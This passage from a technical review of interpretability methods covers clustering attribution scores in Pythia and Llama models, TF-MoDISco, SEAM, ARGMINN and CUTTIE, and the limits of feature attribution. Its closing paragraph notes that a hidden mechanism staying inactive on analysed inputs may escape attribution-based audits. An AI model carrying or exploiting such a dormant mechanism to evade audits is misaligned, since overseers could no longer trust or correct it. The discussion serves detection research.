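Michaud and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with 500 known subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of 1s, and extra bits indicated which subtask applied. Gradients were more alike on average within a subtask than between subtasks.

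The cluster sizes were wrong, however. The researchers had made each subtask's frequency proportional to its rank to the power −1.4, so the tenth most common should have been 25 times rarer than the first. The cluster sizes followed a power of about −1.1, which would make it only 13 times rarer. The researchers did not report how many examples were put in the right cluster, which would have been a more direct test.

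For a real model, they used the smallest in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model correctly gave a probability above 90%, and set the number of clusters to 400. They left out predictions that the model could make by copying an earlier phrase, partly because the method had trouble grouping them.

Many, but not all, of the clusters looked coherent. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token every time, though one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. Michaud and colleagues judged by inspection that the model usually predicted the repeated token for a consistent reason, but they did not intervene on the model to test this.

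Their theory predicted that cluster sizes would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They consider the two values compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the toy test was off by 0.3 in the other direction, so if the same bias affected the real model, the true value would be even further from the prediction.

The method also puts each prediction in a single cluster, although the researchers think most predictions draw on several skills. They call the method "neither very principled nor scalable".

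### Clustering by what happens inside the model

Newer methods cluster the attribution scores of a language model's internal parts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) presents the best-tested of those covered here. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal connections that is enough to perform a task. Researchers usually find one by averaging the connections' attribution scores over many examples, which assumes the model handles them all the same way.

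Rai and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by mixing two tasks, addition and questions about which object is in which box. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. "Nothing" means that they replaced the activity of every connection with activity from a different prompt. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with circuits made of 5% of its connections:

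| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. A TF-MoDISco cluster that averages two motifs has the same problem.

To address this, they first cluster the examples and then find a circuit for each cluster. For each example, they list the connections that together account for 99% of the attribution, compress the list to 20 numbers, and apply k-means, a standard clustering method. They tested the method on three language models.

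When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, a mix of two tasks, each with three variants, produced seven clusters. The circuits from one task's clusters were close to useless on almost all examples of the other task.

Separating variants of one task was harder. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked properly on the other, which is the best evidence that the model handles them differently. Clustering largely separated the variants in all seven. The circuits found from the clusters clearly divided the variants in four of these pairs, while circuits from random splits of the data divided them in two pairs. In the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

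Rai and colleagues had to supply the number of clusters for these variants, because the automatic choice produced too many. Random splitting is also a weak baseline, since addition problems and questions about boxes look so different that clustering by wording alone would probably separate them too.

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) compared their clusters with ones based on meaning alone. They sampled 500 answers from the model Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions, then clustered each question's answers by both their meaning and the attributions of the model's internal features. To test a cluster, they strengthened or weakened the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions for its most central answer, and measured how the model's preference for the cluster's answers changed.

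The strength of the intervention correlated with the change in preference at 0.2 to 0.4. With clusters based on meaning alone, the correlation was near zero. Some of this advantage is built into the test. An attribution estimates what changing a feature would do, so answers with similar attributions should respond similarly. The modest correlations suggest the estimates are only roughly right.

### Validation without a catalogue

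In the language experiments, task labels are the closest substitute for a motif catalogue, but they record how people divide up the tasks. If a cluster doesn't match the labels, the method may have failed, or the model's computation may be divided differently.

Planted artefacts, like planted motifs, can reveal what a method misses, but they tend to be simple. A colour that covers a whole digit is much easier to define than "men's upper bodies", so success with colours is weak evidence that a method can find subtler artefacts.

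Choosing what to change in an intervention was easy for the copyright tag, which one can cut out and paste elsewhere. It is harder to remove "continuing a sequence" from a sentence without changing much else. One can intervene on the model's internal features instead, but then it is less certain that the change matches the description.

People still have to judge whether a pattern is a fault, because no calculation could establish that a classifier should ignore hurdles when identifying horses. But calling a cluster "interpretable" is a weak test, because people can find something in common among almost any set of examples. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters 780,000 tokens from a 14-million-parameter language model and reports that the model responds to hundreds of patterns. Its survey is far larger than Michaud and colleagues', but finding more readable clusters doesn't strengthen the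 evidence for any one of them.

### How names go wrong

The most obvious error is to name the wrong feature as the one a cluster shares. Anders and colleagues identified a "rounded corners" artefact in photographs of stoles, but every photograph in the cluster also showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. When they tried to remove the artefact at a late layer, the network relied less on the stole, and the attribution on the corners increased.

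A name can also be right for one model and wrong for another. The two models that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied both recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, but the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which may be an easy view to recognise.

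What people expect to find can also affect how they interpret clusters. The two most distinct clusters for swimming trunks contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, but someone looking for artefacts might assume that the most distinct clusters are artefacts. In text, people tend to look at the content. When Cho and colleagues asked who sang a certain song, the coarsest clusters differed mainly in the style and formatting of the answer, and the singers named varied widely within each cluster. A reader who saw only a few answers from each cluster could easily have labelled the clusters by singer.

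Such preferences remain when a language model does the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes instructions for a model to group and name the 50 most influential internal features for a prompt. The instructions favour names that make the result easy to read. They forbid groups for grammatical or structural patterns and require those features to go into "Ungrouped". If a prediction depended mainly on grammar, the named groups would leave out most of the explanation.

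One safeguard is to give the name to people who have not seen the cluster and ask them to pick out its members from a mixed set of new inputs. If they can't, the name is too vague or describes the wrong feature. This test would not be enough for the photographs of stoles, because people would pick the same pictures whether the name was "rounded corners" or "blue stole". To find out which feature the network uses, we would need an image that has one but not the other.

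## Whether recovered patterns reveal the network's mechanism

Patterns that match known motifs, pass insertion tests and return after retraining can look like a description of how a network works. The argument for reading them that way has three premises:

- An attribution score measures what a base does to the network's output.
- A pattern that recurs in the scores is a unit that the network uses repeatedly.
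- Clustering separates these units without adding or losing any.

If all three premises are true, the clusters are the network's building blocks. Each premise is roughly true of some networks but can be false of others.

### What an attribution score measures

Suppose a network computes max(A, B), where A is 1 if the sequence contains motif A and 0 otherwise, and B does the same for motif B. When both motifs are present, the output is 1, and removing either one alone leaves it at 1. *In silico* mutagenesis therefore scores both motifs at zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. This is the same saturation as in the earlier toy network with a capped output.

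Shapley values avoid the zeros. A motif's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the motifs are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Whichever motif comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. These scores add up to the output, but adding or removing A never changes the output by 0.5. A's effect is 1 without B and 0 with B, which a single score can't show.

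Attribution methods can disagree on the direction of a base's effect, so they cannot all be measuring that effect. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* shows scores from one network for five sequences with planted TAL1 and GATA1 motifs. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and *in silico* mutagenesis disagreed heavily, and sometimes gave scores of opposite sign to the same motif.

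*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the problem is unavoidable for methods with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

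The theorem is about inferring how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for instance whether it rises or falls. In the worst case, any rule that infers this from a complete and linear score alone is no better than guessing. For example, suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and the output is 0 at both. Completeness forces the score to be zero, but the output could be rising, falling or flat at 1, depending on what it does in between. The gradient at 1 would distinguish these cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it does so reliably for small enough changes.

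A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also trained networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods such as the gradient did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

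The proof does not carry over directly to DNA, because it requires features that can take more than a few values, and an entry in a one-hot table is either 0 or 1. A base also has only three possible substitutes, so *in silico* mutagenesis can try them all. This is the kind of repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But it tests only single changes, and the rule max(A, B) becomes visible only when both motifs change together. A 1,000-base input has 3,000 possible single changes and about 4.5 million possible pairs of changes.

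### The same patterns from different rules

Even if every score were right, networks that combine motifs in different ways could produce the same list of patterns. Here are three networks, with A and B defined as before:

| Network computes | Output with both motifs | Shapley score of each motif | Output with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2AB | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 max(A, B) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

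In sequences with both motifs, all three networks have the same attribution scores, so TF-MoDISco would find the same two patterns in each. Yet A alone raises the output of the network that computes A + B and has no effect on the one that computes 2AB. Someone who used the list of patterns to design a new sequence would not know whether A is enough to raise the output without B.

The attribution scores contain some of the missing information. In sequences with only motif A, the motif scores 1 in the first network and 0 in 2AB. But sites that score zero do not become seqlets, and the pattern averages only the sites that do, so the difference disappears during clustering. An insertion test can recover the difference.

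Some rules can't be captured even by giving each motif on the list a weight. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network* describes a rule under which a sequence is positive if it contains A and B, or C and D, and negative if it contains any other pair. If each motif adds a fixed amount to a sequence's total, the totals for AB and CD have the same sum as the totals for AC and BD. AB and CD therefore can't both be above a threshold while AC and BD are both below it.

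The factor REST follows a similar rule that the two halves of its motif must be in the right order and orientation. On simulated sequences that tested this rule, a network that only adds up motif scores was 73.4% accurate, compared with 90.9% for one that can represent combinations. A list with the entries "left half" and "right half" would be correct but would omit the required order and orientation.

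Some tools measure such interactions directly. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) introduce SQUID in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*. SQUID fits a simpler model to a network's predictions for a chosen set of related sequences, and this model can include terms for interactions within and between regulatory elements. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) presents a larger-scale method that alters Enformer's long inputs to find which elements raise or lower a gene's predicted activity and how they affect one another.

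### The same outputs from different internals

*In silico* mutagenesis uses only a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every sequence will get the same scores and the same patterns, even if they compute the output differently. Koo and Eddy's networks came close to this case. They were equally accurate, although some stored whole motifs in their first-layer filters and others stored only fragments.

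DeepLIFT is a partial exception, because it works back through the network's own connections. Both of these formulas give 1 if either motif is present and 0 if neither is:

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

A + max(0, B − 2A)

When both motifs are present and the reference has neither, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each motif a score of 0.5 under the first formula. Under the second, it gives A 1 and B 0. The scores depend on how the network computes its output, but a reader couldn't infer the formula from them. B's score of 0 could also mislead, since B alone would raise the output to 1.

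In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell the networks apart, whereas recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

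Ordinary training also produces such differences. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the answer, they replaced the activity of a set of units with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one.

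Looking inside a network does not guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. More than one explanation fitted in every case. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal activity.

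### What clustering adds and leaves out

TF-MoDISco's merging thresholds are set by hand, so the number of patterns it returns depends partly on those settings. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network* reports an example using simulated sequences in which SPI1 was the only planted motif. TF-MoDISco returned 17 patterns that matched SPI1 and 10 that did not.

The 17 copies are unlikely to be separate units of the network. The other ten may be noise, or they may be strings that the network responds to by mistake. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to 55% on sequences that the researchers built without the SPI1 motif but with short strings that strongly activated its filters. A pattern that misdescribes the data can therefore still describe the network accurately.

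Clustering can also lose information. In the comparison described earlier, Avsec and colleagues found that linear models predicted changes in DNA accessibility better from BPNet's last shared layer, which has 64 values for every base, than from the motif instances. The motif list therefore didn't capture everything BPNet had learned.

Avsec and colleagues conclude that the layer encodes features "beyond linear, additive effects of the motif instances". The 2AB network shows how this could happen. Its output is 2 when both motifs are present and 0 otherwise. The best linear model based on the two motifs is A + B − 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for all four combinations of A and B. If a layer already contains the product AB, a linear model based on that layer can be exactly right.

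Another possible explanation is that the list missed some useful motifs, because it covered only the 11 patterns that the researchers had selected from 33, and the scan for instances had its own thresholds. The layer may also describe the strength of each site more finely than the list does. Linear models with all 33 patterns, or with terms for pairs of motifs, would help to separate these explanations.

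The comparison also does not show how much BPNet relies on the extra information. The researchers trained BPNet to predict binding, then used its last layer to predict changes in accessibility. A linear model can use information in that layer that has little effect on BPNet's own predictions.

### Clustering whole attribution maps

*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SEAM, a method that clusters the scores of entire sequences instead of seqlets. SEAM starts from one sequence and typically makes 100,000 variants, each with about 10% of its bases mutated at random. It then computes each variant's attribution map, the full set of scores along the sequence, and clusters the maps.

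All the variants come from the same sequence, so their positions already line up, and SEAM does not need to cut out seqlets or align them. A cluster can therefore show that two sites gain or lose importance together, whereas TF-MoDISco would put them into two separate patterns.

To find out what defines a cluster, SEAM uses entropy to measure how much each position varies among the cluster's sequences. At a 10% mutation rate, a position that makes no difference still has its original base in 90% of the sequences, so its entropy is 0.63 bits. An entropy near zero means that all the sequences have the same base there, so the base is probably essential to whatever the maps have in common. An entropy well above 0.63 bits means that the position varies more than random mutation alone would explain. This usually happens where the cluster's sequences have all lost a binding site, since many different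 mutations can destroy the same site.

One of Seitz and colleagues' examples resembles the 2AB network. They applied SEAM to a network that predicts where cells start to copy DNA into RNA, and analysed the start region of the gene *PIK3R3*. Two mutations together created a motif called a CAAT box and reversed the predicted direction of copying, while either mutation alone had little effect. The reversal also relied on an initiator, a motif that was already in the original sequence but had no predicted function until the CAAT box appeared nearby. A list of motifs could include both the CAAT box and the initiator without showing this dependence.

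SEAM also separates each map into a foreground and a background. The foreground is made up of the scores that change between clusters, and these mostly fall on binding sites. The background is a diffuse signal that stays nearly the same in every cluster. At the start region of the gene *PPIF*, the background followed the local proportion of G and C, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer. TF-MoDISco cannot report such a signal because a seqlet covers only a few dozen bases.

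Seitz and colleagues found similar backgrounds with different attribution methods and in networks trained on DNase-seq and ATAC-seq data. They conclude that the background probably reflects real properties of DNA. The agreement between the two experiments makes an enzyme's preference an unlikely cause. But the background's stability may result partly from how the variants were designed. In a region that is 70% G and C, mutating 10% of the bases at random lowers that share only to about 67%, so any response to overall composition will hardly change.

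SEAM describes the surroundings of one sequence at a time, so it does not produce a general list of motifs. Seitz and colleagues also acknowledge that SEAM, like the attribution maps it uses, assumes that effects add up, so it can miss more complex dependencies.

### A network with readable motifs

Another approach is to build a network whose motifs are visible without attribution scores. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network* presents one called ARGMINN. Its first layer has 8 to 20 filters, and a training penalty encourages each to learn one whole motif. The penalty applies when two filters respond to nearby stretches of a sequence and both have weights on the same bases. It grows with those weights and with the weaker filter's response, so it discourages two filters from learning the same motif.

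The filters feed into attention layers, which learn how motifs combine. Each layer takes the filters' responses directly as input, so a high attention score indicates a particular motif at a particular place in the sequence.

The researchers compared ARGMINN's filters with patterns from TF-MoDISco on six simulated datasets. These are some of the results, where similarity is −log₁₀ of Tomtom's q-value for the closest pattern, so higher is better:

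| Planted motif | Copies, ARGMINN | Copies, TF-MoDISco | Similarity, ARGMINN | Similarity, TF-MoDISco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 1 | 17 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| TAL1 | 1 | 10 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| GATA1 | 1 | 3 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| JUND, TRE form | 1 | 22 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| JUND, CRE form | 1 | 5 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| CTCF | 1 | 2 | 13.1 | 4.2 |

Both methods found every planted motif. TF-MoDISco's closest pattern was more accurate for TAL1 and both forms of JUND, and ARGMINN's was more accurate in the other eight comparisons. Across the six datasets, TF-MoDISco returned 43 patterns that matched no planted motif, while ARGMINN returned none.

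The comparison favours ARGMINN in two ways. ARGMINN had eight filters on these datasets, so it could not have returned 17 copies of the same pattern. TF-MoDISco also ran on a different network, a small conventional one that was less accurate on all six datasets. On the REST data, that network classified 77% of sequences correctly, compared with 88% for ARGMINN. Some of TF-MoDISco's errors may therefore come from what the smaller network had learned. Running TF-MoDISco on ARGMINN's attribution scores would be a fairer test, because both lists of patterns would then describe the same network.

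On five real datasets, ARGMINN was as accurate as the conventional network or up to 0.7 percentage points less accurate. The researchers expected a small loss, since a network limited to readable motifs is less able to use other signals, such as the proportion of G and C. This restriction is a drawback for someone studying an existing network, which may use those signals.

ARGMINN is also only partly readable. Its attention layers contain small conventional networks that process the selected motifs, and nobody can read a rule directly from their weights. To find the rules, the researchers recorded which motifs received high attention together and how far apart they were. For REST, this recovered the known spacings between the two halves of the motif.

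### Testing which internal units matter

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) presents CUTTIE, a statistical procedure for finding which internal units of a trained network carry information about the measurements the network was trained to predict.

The procedure scores each unit by either its activation, which shows what the unit detects, or its relevance, which shows how much of the prediction passes through it. A unit can have high activation but little relevance if it detects a motif that the later layers ignore. Researchers can use activations to find the units that encode useful information, and relevance to find those that the network also relies on.

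Many units in a layer respond to nearly the same thing, so testing each unit separately may show that none adds information to the others. CUTTIE therefore arranges the units in a tree, with similar ones close together, and tests groups of them, starting with the whole layer. Each test checks whether the group contains information about the measurements that the rest of the layer lacks. If it does, CUTTIE tests the group's two branches, and so on down to single units.

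The threshold becomes stricter for smaller groups. In a layer of 32 units tested at the 5% level, the p-value must be below 0.0125 for a group of eight and below 0.0016 for a single unit. This keeps the chance of any false finding in the layer at about 5%.

A simulation with 32 motifs, one for each internal unit, shows why such a test is useful. The network used 16 of the motifs, of which eight affected the measurements and eight were "shortcuts" that had no effect on them. It ignored the other 16, of which eight affected the measurements and eight did not. Choosing the units with the highest relevance selected both shortcuts and real motifs, and the patterns recovered from the shortcuts were just as clean. CUTTIE generally excluded the shortcuts and, given about 2,000 sequences, found nearly all the real motifs that the network used.

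So a clean pattern is not evidence that a motif affects the measurements. But the shortcuts in this simulation are part of the network's mechanism, since the network uses them. Ranking units by relevance identifies what the network uses, while CUTTIE identifies which of those things are informative. CUTTIE would also not exclude something like Tn5's sequence preference, which helps predict ATAC-seq data.

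The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in the network's five convolutional layers. Many of these units' patterns matched motifs with known roles in the right cell types, such as a TP73 motif for skin cells.

The other 240 units may still matter. The tests checked only for differences between cell types, so they would miss a motif that acts equally in all of them, and they can also miss weak effects. CUTTIE helps researchers choose which units to study, but it does not replace pattern finding. The researchers still used TF-MoDISco to work out which pattern each selected unit detects, and the error guarantee does not cover that step.

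### The case for a list of patterns

Avsec and colleagues defend motif lists as a practical way to make a network understandable, arguing that the alternative is to interpret "millions of cryptic, partially redundant parameters" directly. They then used their list to choose the pairs of motifs for their insertion tests and cell editing.

The list makes such experiments manageable. Eleven motifs form 66 pairs, counting each motif paired with itself. Without a list, one might have to consider all 8.4 million pairs of six-base strings. A list can serve this purpose even if it contains duplicates or leaves out the rules for combining motifs, because the later experiments can reveal both. A missing motif is a more serious problem because nobody will think to test it.

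How much the network's internal workings matter depends on the question. Two networks that give the same output for every sequence will predict the same effect for a mutation, so a biologist who wants to know what the mutation does can ignore their internal differences. The difference between A + B and 2AB does matter to the biologist, but insertion tests can detect it without looking inside the network. The finding that several explanations can fit the same internal activity also weakens the objection that a motif list is not the true mechanism, because there may be no single true mechanism.

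This defence is weaker when the question is about the network itself. He and colleagues mention audits that check whether a hidden mechanism lies behind harmless behaviour. Patterns recovered from ordinary inputs cannot rule out such a mechanism. If it stays inactive on all the inputs analysed, it may leave no trace in their attribution scores for clustering to find.
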